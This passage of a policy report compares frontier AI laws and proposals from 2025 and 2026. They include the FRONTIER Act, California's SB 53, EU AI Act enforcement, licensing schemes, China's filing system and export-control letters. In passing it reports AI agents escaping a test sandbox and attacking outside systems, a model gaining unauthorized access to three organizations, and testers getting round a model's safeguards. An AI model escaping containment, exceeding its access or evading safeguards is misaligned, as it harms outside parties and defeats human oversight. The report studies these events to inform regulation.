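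The FRONTIER Act would partly achieve this. It keeps California's deception category almost word for word but adds "loss of control" of a model, with no requirement that anyone be harmed. An attack by hundreds of escaped agents seems to fit the ordinary meaning of those words. The bill does not define them, though, so a developer could argue that it never lost control of a model whose servers it could have switched off. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, wanted to add language on containment because of the breach. The Under Secretary could also require more information in each report, and a developer could file a report quickly and amend it later.

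In Europe, the dispute is about whether the AI Act covers the event. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Huxiu (2026) argues in *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* that this exclusion leaves open to interpretation whether the main duties extend to an unreleased model. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers contested the Act's reach. According to Hennis (2026) in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, OpenAI filed a serious incident report even though it may not have been required to.

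### Reports on internal use

The breach also shows why a regulator might want to hear about a model before its release. Often only a developer's own staff can use its most capable model, sometimes with fewer safeguards than customers get.

SB 53 requires a large developer to send the state "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its models. The developer must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, according to the text of the law quoted on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The FRONTIER Act would require a similar summary every three months unless the Under Secretary agreed to another schedule.

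California's wording is weak because a summary of "any assessment" covers only what the developer has chosen to assess, and a thorough developer hands over more bad news than a careless one. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies will skip or weaken their assessments if the law sets no minimum for them. The FRONTIER Act would protect better against this, because the Under Secretary could set minimums through the framework rules, and verification organizations would examine the largest developers' internal use. Arnold and Llerena also object that some state laws restrict sharing of these assessments, so a warning with national security implications might stay in a state office that lacks the staff to act on it.

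### What the EU AI Office can do

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to require any provider of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and information. If the answers are insufficient, or its Scientific Panel raises an alert about systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model and its source code. It can then require the provider to comply with the law, reduce a risk or, in the most serious cases, take the model off the market. If the provider offers commitments before that point, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases.

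The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage applies to companies with turnover above €500 million. For the developer in our example, with $4 billion in revenue last year, the limit would be $120 million. Christoph estimates that Alphabet, Google's parent company, could owe more than €9 billion. Article 101 of the Act sets the same 3 percent limit for ignoring an information request or refusing access to a model, although Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1 percent or €7.5 million for these failures. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) also gives the 3 percent limit for misleading answers.

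California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The FRONTIER Act would also set a maximum of $1 million per violation but count each day as a separate violation. Our developer would have to break one rule for 120 days before its maximum federal penalty matched the European maximum.

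The AI Office started using its powers quickly, sending formal requests to more than 30 providers on 24 August. Some concerned security and the risks of the most advanced models, and others concerned copyright and transparency, especially at companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks or had not published summaries of their training content.

The European Commission has spoken more bluntly since the summer's incidents. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that on 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI companies to get their advanced models under control and mentioned the power to recall them. In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. According to a summary of the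 Euronews report, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), the AI Office had found the documents that the companies volunteered insufficient.

All publicly known uses of the new powers are requests for information. Investigations normally start with such requests, so the absence of fines after four months is weak evidence of the Commission's intentions. When the EU's Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest online platforms in 2023, the Commission opened several cases within months but imposed no fines in the first year. The AI Office also prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues", according to Wilson Sonsini.

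Staffing may limit oversight more than the law does. Christoph describes the unit that oversees systemic-risk models as small and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. The policy group Pour Demain found that the AI Office's projected staff and budget looked inadequate, and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Meanwhile, the AI Office has taken on more work, including supervising many AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model.

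The AI Office gets help from a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, and it has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. Whistleblowers could be especially valuable to an office that can't inspect every company, since they can tell it which documents to ask for.

### Two kinds of audit

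An auditor can check whether a developer has followed its own framework or judge whether the framework is good enough. Suppose our developer promises in its framework to test each model with 50 questions about dangerous biology and to hold back any model that gets more than 40 right. The model gets 38, and the developer releases it. An auditor checking compliance would confirm that the developer ran the test and that the model scored 38, and the developer would pass. An auditor judging adequacy would ask whether 50 questions can reveal if a model would help someone make a weapon, and why the limit is 40.

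SB 53 and the RAISE Act require neither kind of audit. The FRONTIER Act would require both, but the second only for the very largest developers.

Every large developer would have to hire an outside auditor each year to check compliance. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and payment could not depend on the result. The auditor would get access to staff, systems and unredacted records, although the developer could require the auditor to read the records on the premises and could restrict note-taking. The auditor would report whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its framework, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

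Very large developers would also have to retain an independent verification organization, a private assessor licensed by the Under Secretary. To get a license, an organization would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for measuring risk. The organization would report on the developer at least every six months. After each report, the developer would have 14 days to describe how it was responding to the recommendations, and the organization would have another 7 days to say whether the response was adequate. The developer would have to send the main findings and this opinion to the Under Secretary within 30 days of receiving the report.

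Between scheduled reports, the organization would have to report within seven days if an earlier finding no longer held. It would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could issue an emergency order. The Under Secretary could also demand an extra assessment at any time, for instance after an incident.

The organization would judge whether safeguards were adequate by asking whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This is a sensible question, but there is no accepted way to answer it. Two competent organizations could differ a hundredfold on the chance that a model will help cause a pandemic. The standard also allows a very useful model to carry more risk than a less useful one, and developers tend to expect large benefits from their models. Regulations could narrow the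 range of estimates by setting minimum requirements for assessments, but someone would still have to estimate the value of future benefits.

The developer would choose its own verification organization, so it might look for a lenient one. The bill counters this mainly by requiring the Under Secretary to revoke an organization's license if models it verified had inadequate safeguards, unless the organization had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make. This gives the organization a strong reason to put its doubts in writing. The threat of lawsuits would add little pressure to be careful, because a licensed organization would be immune from claims over a catastrophe unless someone proved with clear and convincing evidence that its willful misconduct had caused death or serious injury.

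A bad assessment would not automatically stop a release. The penalties for developers cover failures such as refusing access, missing a deadline or misleading the government. The bill does not generally require developers to follow every recommendation, although the Under Secretary could write regulations on when they must take corrective action. Without such regulations, a developer that disagreed with its assessor would mostly face bad publicity and government attention, unless the danger was imminent.

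It is also unclear whether enough qualified assessors exist. Covered developers would not have to retain one until a year after the Under Secretary had licensed an organization able to take on a client, and Congress's audit agency would report every year on the market for assessors.

| | EU AI Act and Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to government | Within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP | No register | Disclosure statement | Disclosure statement, renewed yearly |
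| Usual deadline for an incident report | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside checks | AI Office may evaluate; Code calls for outside evaluators in most cases | None required | None required | Yearly compliance audit; verification organization for very large developers |
| Main penalty, up to | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation per day |

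### SB 53's first year

The Carnegie study describes SB 53 as a way of gathering evidence. Legislators risk locking in bad rules if they regulate a fast-moving technology too early, and acting too late if they wait. The law therefore lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose what they are doing, and leaves the government to check. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends the law on similar grounds, arguing that disclosure leaves room to experiment while legislators learn which harms are real. AEI also considers mandatory transparency the right place to start.

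This argument depends on having evidence, and in the first year much of the evidence did not come through the law. OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face breach voluntarily, and Anthropic and Meta then disclosed similar incidents. SB 53 covered none of them. OpenAI also chose how much outside investigators could see. METR and Redwood could study only events from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had noticed odd behavior in May, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked.

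Checks on compliance have also been weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) warned that California would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to find violations. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. Attorney General Rob Bonta has since announced an investigation into the breach.

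A disclosure law could still work. California could fix much of the problem by widening the definition of an incident and adding a power to ask follow-up questions. The Carnegie study recommends more reporting on serious incidents and a stronger system of outside evaluation. Even OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, now wants a tougher SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

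Two new California laws deal with independent checks on AI, but neither makes a developer submit to an audit (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). SB 813 lets the state designate independent verification organizations, but developers do not have to use them. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register from 2029. On 18 November the state published recommendations calling for mandatory independent verification during training as well as at release, baseline standards set by the state, and wider incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The legislature would still have to enact most of these recommendations, and Congress could block some of them.

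### Whether federal law should displace state law

Preemption is when federal law overrides state law. President Trump's December 2025 executive order tried to discourage state AI laws without waiting for Congress. It provided for a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court, and told agencies to consider withholding some federal funds from states that have them. But an executive order directs federal agencies and can't repeal a state law by itself, so SB 53 remains in force unless a court blocks it or Congress overrides it.

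In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years while requiring audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Labor unions, consumer advocates and other House Democrats opposed it. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

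The FRONTIER Act, which the two introduced in July, grew out of that draft. It would preempt state law on a narrower range of subjects than the draft, but with no end date. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. They could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect children, set rules for their own purchases and enforce general laws on matters such as fraud. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive federal reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules.

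These three areas make up most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Whether the existing laws would survive depends on how the word "new" is interpreted. It could refer to obligations that a state creates after the bill passes, in which case the current laws would stand, or to any obligations beyond those in federal law. The sponsors say they want a single national standard, which favors the second reading, but a court would probably have to decide.

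The clause also protects developers that the bill doesn't regulate, because it covers anyone who builds or trains an AI model, with no minimum for compute or spending. A state could not require a risk report from the developer of a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, even though the federal duties would not apply to that model. The bill would also displace California's plan for mandatory verification, because it bars states from making audits or approvals a condition of training or release.

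If the bill displaced existing state laws, developers could also spend months with few duties on catastrophic risk under either state or federal law. The preemption clause has no delayed start, but developers would have a year to publish their first federal frameworks, and the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up the system for incident reports. Congress could avoid this gap by delaying preemption until the federal duties begin.

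The case for preemption is that frontier models are national products. A developer can't sensibly train one version for California and another for Illinois, and fifty sets of audits would take time from people who could be working on safety. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents the bill as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules. The federal government also has intelligence agencies and technical staff that no state can match, which matters most for weapons and cyberattacks.

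So far, however, state laws have been fairly similar. California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes state bills as converging on published safety frameworks. States have also acted faster than Congress. They passed the only American laws that impose these duties, and California proposed changes within four months of the Hugging Face breach. If Congress overrode those laws and then took years to update its own, no state could fill the gaps.

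On paper, the FRONTIER Act is stronger than SB 53 in most respects, with faster incident reports, compulsory audits and larger potential fines. Replacing state laws with these rules is more attractive than the executive order's approach, which offered nothing in their place. But Congress could adopt the stronger federal rules and still let states add to them, as it does in many other fields.

SB 53 already contains a milder way to avoid duplication. The statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, allows California's emergency office to designate federal incident reporting rules that are at least substantially equivalent to the state's, so that developers can comply by following the federal rules. If the federal rules later became weaker, the state could go back to requiring its own reports.

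## Licensing: proposals to require approval before training or release

Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July 2026, a developer could usually release a model even if its licensed assessor had criticized it. A licensing law for models would instead make the developer wait for a public authority's approval.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration must approve a new drug before a company can sell it, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner design before airlines can carry passengers in it. No American or EU statute yet requires similar approval for general-purpose AI models, although the Trump administration now runs what Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls a de facto licensing system.

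### The parts of a license

Suppose the developer in the previous section has finished its 2 × 10^26 FLOP model and needs permission to release it. The law must specify what triggers the requirement to apply, such as a compute threshold, and who the applicant is. Identifying the applicant is simple when one company trains and hosts the model, but harder when a second company fine-tunes published weights and a third sells the result.

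The law also needs a standard of proof, and the outcome in doubtful cases depends on who has to meet it. Serious doubt about a model's safety keeps it off the market if the developer must show that it is safe, but not if the government must show that it is dangerous.

Neither side can prove much by testing alone. If a model passes n independent trials without a failure, a tester can be 95 percent confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. So 3,000 clean trials support the claim that the model fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. A claim of less than once in a million requires 3 million clean trials, and a popular chatbot handles more requests than that in a day. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble what real attackers will try, which nobody can guarantee.

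An agency usually decides on the application, though private assessors may do the testing. The agency needs a deadline, and the law should specify what happens if it misses one. If a missed deadline counts as approval, an understaffed agency will let models through without proper review, but if it counts as refusal, the agency will hold up harmless models.

The agency may want to approve a model on conditions, such as requiring the developer to keep it hosted and not publish the weights. A developer that is refused approval needs a way to appeal. The agency also needs the power to revoke approval, because people will discover things about a model after release that testing didn't reveal. However, revoking approval would do little about an open-weight model.

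### The first proposals

Licensing became a serious proposal in the United States in 2023. That May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. In July, Anderljung and colleagues from universities, think tanks and several AI companies published a paper on the subject. *Frontier AI Regulation* proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and some means of enforcement, which might include licenses to deploy or even develop frontier models. It reserved licensing for the riskiest activities and warned that requiring licenses for the systems of the time could be too burdensome.

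Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, went further in September 2023 with a short legislative framework. An independent oversight body would license companies that built sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To keep a license, a company would have to test its models before deployment, manage risks and report incidents. The framework left out most other parts of a licensing system, including a passing standard and a deadline.

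ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, proposed a stricter scheme in *A Narrow Path* (2024). National regulators would license the training of powerful models, so developers would need approval before training began. Regulators would also license the models' later applications and the operators of large computing clusters.

### Compulsory testing without a pass mark

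Hawley and Blumenthal returned to the issue in September 2025 with the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to join a Department of Energy testing program and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Red teams, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, would try to get around the model's safeguards at least as skillfully as real criminals might.

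A developer that did not take part could not deploy its model, and the bill counts publishing the weights as deployment. The fine is at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. A year of violations would cost the developer in our example at least $365 million, or about 9 percent of last year's $4 billion revenue.

Although this resembles licensing, the bill sets no standard that a model must meet. A developer could lawfully release a model that failed every test, after cooperating and receiving the department's report. The bill also sets no deadline for the department to finish its tests and gives developers no special route of appeal. It does not explain when a developer has participated enough, so a slow or hostile department might be able to delay a release without refusing it.

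The sponsors' plan makes more sense as a first stage. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to send Congress recommendations for permanent oversight, including possible licensing requirements, based on the test results. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Congress would also have to approve any new definition of the models covered.

### Proposals to let the government refuse

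In a 10 June 2026 essay titled "Policy on the AI Exponential", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing of AI models by a qualified third party, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Under his proposal, the government could block a model if it judged the risks unacceptable based on the assessment. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments* reports that Amodei would limit this power to biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research, and would add protections against political favoritism.

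Anthropic published a more detailed framework at the same time. According to Quartz (2026), it would cover models above 10^25 FLOP from companies with more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. Unlike the original FRONTIER Act, the framework would therefore cover a company that spends heavily on AI research but has no revenue.

OpenAI had published its own federal framework eight days earlier, and its most important disagreement with Anthropic is over whether a deployment could be blocked. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares Anthropic's plan to FAA certification because the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed evaluation. Under OpenAI's plan, the evaluator could not block a deployment, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline.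 OpenAI's plan is therefore closer to mandatory evaluation than to licensing.

Amodei's wording still puts the burden on the government to find that a model is too dangerous. A strict license would put the burden on the developer, as the MONITOR Act would. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the bill in Congress on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and that independent verification organizations would do the testing.

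The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two House Democrats and a Republican, would have government evaluators work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, could also limit how fast a company's models gained capabilities and require human oversight of the company's research. Hashim and colleagues point out that most of these measures would take 18 months to start, although the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once.

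Support for a power to refuse approval had grown over the autumn. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were considering one in September, in a draft that would also have overridden state AI laws. Two days after that report, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other groups wrote to Senate leaders to ask for binding standards that the government, not the companies, would set. They also asked Congress to leave states free to go further. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors also want states to have that freedom, and *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the bill as "a floor – not a ceiling".

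Representative Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act in the same direction. The new version lets the government block dangerous models and no longer overrides stronger state laws, but it still has no binding federal safety standards. Representative Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

### Hazard levels and resident examiners

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy document from November, borrows from the regulation of nuclear sites, laboratories and banks. Federal agencies would define hazard levels for AI and list the safeguards each level requires, much as laboratories follow stricter rules for deadlier germs. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would have six months to publish them and a plan for putting them into practice.

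Teams of federal examiners would then work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, as American bank supervisors already do at the largest banks. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models, and would check the safeguards while a model was still in development. Examiners who see the training logs during development can object right away, whereas an agency that receives only the finished model has to learn about it while the developer waits.

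The document would require independent testing before deployment only for AI used in high-risk military and intelligence missions. A company that knowingly hid serious risks in that work could face penalties for the resulting harm. Everyone else would be closely supervised, but ordinary commercial developers would not have to apply for approval to release a model, and examiners would have no power to refuse a release. The strength of this supervision would depend on what an examiner could do about a company that ignored a warning.

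| Proposal or system | When the main check happens | Who examines the model | Can the government refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Before release | Department of Energy | Only if the developer does not take part |
| Anthropic's framework | Before release | Outside assessors | Yes, for four kinds of risk |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | During development | Resident federal examiners | No general power stated |
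| MONITOR Act | Before release | Independent verification organizations | Yes, release needs approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Before internal use and before release | Government evaluators inside companies | Yes |
| China's filing system | Before a public service launches | The provider, then the internet regulator | Yes |

### China's filing system

China has had a form of prior approval since 2023. A provider must complete a security assessment and a filing if it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people, a description broad enough to cover most chatbots. In practice, the provider cannot launch until the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, accepts the filing.

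Providers register their algorithms with the central regulator and also file the generative service with its provincial office (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026, in *Cybersecurity 2026*). A company that builds an application on somebody else's filed model only registers with the local office. Products must display the model's name and its filing or registration number.

A February 2024 document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, describes the assessment. The provider tests its model on at least 1,000 questions drawn from a bank that covers 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of forbidden questions. It can refuse no more than 5 percent of a sample of questions it should answer, so a provider can't pass with a chatbot that refuses everything. A national standard based on the document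 took effect in November 2025.

The first group of risks is political and includes content that incites people to overthrow the state. Other risks include discrimination and privacy violations. With a 90 percent pass mark, a model could give 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 and still pass. That may be tolerable for rude or biased answers, but it would seem too low a standard for biological weapons.

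China's regulator had accepted 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). By the end of February 2026 the total was 796, with another 481 applications registered locally, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. That is about 41 new services a month. The regulator added 72 services and 49 local registrations in its March and April 2026 update. These figures show that an agency can run prior approval without stopping an industry, but not how many applicants it turned away or persuaded to change their models.

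China's filing system doesn't cover much of what worries supporters of licensing elsewhere. Because the rules apply only to public services, a Chinese company can train a model of any size or use it internally without filing. The rules also don't clearly cover a company that only publishes weights. An agent could break out of a Chinese laboratory's test environment even though the laboratory never had a reason to file.

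### Objections and replies

Critics of licensing worry first that it would weaken competition. A large company can hire staff to handle applications, while a start-up may run out of money waiting for an answer. Established companies can also lobby for standards that suit their own methods. Some of the best-known calls for licensing have come from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, which adds to the worry.

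Supporters reply that a high threshold exempts start-ups. That is a good answer for Anthropic's framework, which has revenue and spending tests, but a weaker one for the AI Risk Evaluation Act, which has no such tests and would apply its minimum penalty of $1 million a day to small companies as well as to Google. Even a well-drawn threshold can't stop large companies from influencing the standards, so a licensing agency would need technical staff who can argue with them.

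The Institute for Security and Technology notes that OpenAI's plan relies on evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and a supply of certified assessors that do not yet exist. Developing these will take years. Any license with a passing standard faces the same problem, so six months looks optimistic for a complete set of hazard levels.

One reply is that the government can begin before the science is finished. Hawley and Blumenthal proposed making developers take the tests first and setting pass marks later. Another is that the government can start by licensing safeguards, since an inspector doesn't need to know how dangerous a model is to check whether a company encrypts its weights and limits who can copy them. Both replies seem right, but they justify a gradual start, not an agency that rules on every risk from its first day.

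Delay does harm even when the agency eventually approves a model. Hospitals wait longer for a better diagnostic model, and software companies for one that would find flaws in their code before criminals do. The agency could reduce this harm by allowing a limited release while it finished its review. Developers also change their models often, and a separate application for each new version would overwhelm the agency. Aviation regulators distinguish minor changes to a design from major ones, and an AI agency could do the same. Deciding which changes are minor would be difficult, though, because a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards.

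A government could abuse the power to refuse approval. It might favor a company whose owner supports the president, or hint that approval would come faster if a chatbot gave friendlier answers about the government. China's tests show that the same procedure can screen for weapons and for dissent. Amodei would limit the grounds for refusal, and the November framework would likewise keep examiners away from content moderation and business decisions. These limits need published criteria, written reasons and a court that can overturn a refusal. Without them, a company refused approval could not show that the agency had treated it differently from its rivals.

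In the United States, a developer would probably also argue that licensing violates the First Amendment. Courts there are deeply suspicious of "prior restraint", meaning a rule that stops people from publishing until an official agrees. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system for approving films. It said the censor must bear the burden of proof, decide within a short fixed period and go promptly to court. In 1999 a federal appeals panel applied similar reasoning to encryption source code and ruled against the government's export licensing rules, though the court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case.

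The government would answer that it is regulating what a product can do, not the ideas people express with it. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court allowed a permit system for large events in parks without all the *Freedman* safeguards, because the permits did not depend on what people planned to say. A licensing law aimed at models that help with nerve agents falls somewhere between film censorship and park permits, and it is hard to predict how courts would treat it. A law with narrow grounds for refusal, a short deadline and quick appeal would have a better chance of surviving than one that let an agency wait indefinitely. Requiring a license to publish weights would probably raise a more serious free-speech question than requiring one to sell access to a hosted model.

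### Approval before training or before release

An agency that decides before training has no model to test, but it can examine the planned amount of compute, the company's security, the design of its test environments and its record with earlier models. If it finds problems, it can stop the project before there are any weights to steal. But it will know little about what the model will be able to do, so it will refuse some projects that would have been harmless and approve others that turn out to be harmful.

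Regulators have much better evidence if they decide before release rather than before training, because testers can ask the actual model for help with a weapon or an attack and see what it does. Approval at this stage is well suited to catching misuse by customers, and it is the last chance to act before a developer publishes the weights. But by then a thief may have taken a copy, and the developer may have used the model for months to write code or build its successor.

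A release license would not have applied during the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI was still testing an unreleased model. To prevent the breach, a regulator would have had to inspect the sandbox before the test began. The episode is also awkward for supporters of licensing, because they want developers to run more tests of that kind.

Requiring approval before internal use, as the SAFE AI Act would, covers part of this gap. Government evaluators would have a real model to examine and could impose conditions before thousands of employees or automated researchers started using it. The law would still have to specify whether safety tests count as internal use. If they do, evaluators would need an approved way to run the first tests. If they don't, a breach like the one in July could happen before anyone had applied for approval.

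A license to train could cover the laboratory, so that the agency would not have to predict what a model will be able to do. The agency would approve the company's security and test environments once, inspect them regularly, and require the developer to pause training at agreed amounts of compute so that evaluators could test a checkpoint. The developer would need separate approval for release. This approach would give the government a chance to act at each stage, but it would cost the most to run and would work only if the government could detect large unreported training runs.

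## How the United States came to approve releases in 2026

The executive branch began to give and withhold approval for AI model releases while Congress was still debating whether to require it, and without a new law for the purpose. Between April and August 2026, the Trump administration used an export-control order, private requests to companies and an unpublished review framework to influence when leading models came out and who could use them first.

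### From Mythos to the June executive order

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave access only to selected companies and agencies so that they could fix weaknesses in their own systems, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

Anthropic and the government were already in a dispute. The company had refused to loosen contract terms that barred the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. In late February and early March, President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The US District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's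 record justifying those actions "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Because of this history, many observers suspected a grudge when the government acted against Anthropic again in June.

Trump was due to sign an order on AI security on May 21 but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump signed a milder version on June 2, with a review period of 30 days instead of the 90 reportedly in the earlier plan.

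The final text, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' cyber abilities and set a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. In the same 60 days, the agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" that would get the model early.

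A developer can't work out in advance whether a classified threshold will cover its model, as it could with a compute threshold, so it has to ask. The 30 days also come before the trusted partners get the model, rather than before the public does, so the whole process could take much longer than a month.

The order states that nothing in its section on model review authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This disclaimer limits only what agencies can do under that section, not their powers under other laws. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used one of those other laws.

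### The June 12 letter

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before letting any foreign national use its two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5, which had the stronger safeguards, had launched three days earlier. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but not permanent residents. Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply. It could not sort its users by nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

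The letter relied on the Export Administration Regulations, whose legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. These rules cover software and technical information as well as physical goods, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces them. BIS usually publishes what needs a license and for which destinations, but it can also use an "is informed" letter to tell one company privately that a particular export now needs a license. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public comment period that usually comes before a new rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China.

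The letter cited two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Under 15 CFR 744.22(b), BIS can require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Under 50 USC 4817(b)(1), the Commerce Department can set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

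The department used the idea of a "deemed export" to cover people inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national in California, the regulations treat the release as an export to that person's home country. An engineer who shows restricted chip designs to a Chinese colleague in the next office may need a license. The department reasoned that Anthropic's models were controlled technology, that letting people use a model released the technology to them, and that each release to a foreign national was an export.

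According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The provision on military intelligence is a poor basis for the letter, because it concerns a short list of countries and the letter covered every foreigner in the world. To use that provision to keep a Canadian programmer from using Fable 5, the government would have to argue that the model might reach Chinese or Russian spies through Canada. The provision on emerging technologies has no list of countries, so it fits the letter's scope better, but it only authorizes controls on exports and similar transfers.

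The two sides also disagreed about the facts. Sacks said a company trusted by both sides, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that could turn the model into a working cyberweapon. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when Anthropic refused. Anthropic said the tester had found a narrow method that exposed a few minor vulnerabilities. It said the government had known about them before the release, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had them too.

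The government put no similar controls on GPT-5.5, which makes its explanation harder to accept. Mayer Brown criticized the legal reasoning but still thought the reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

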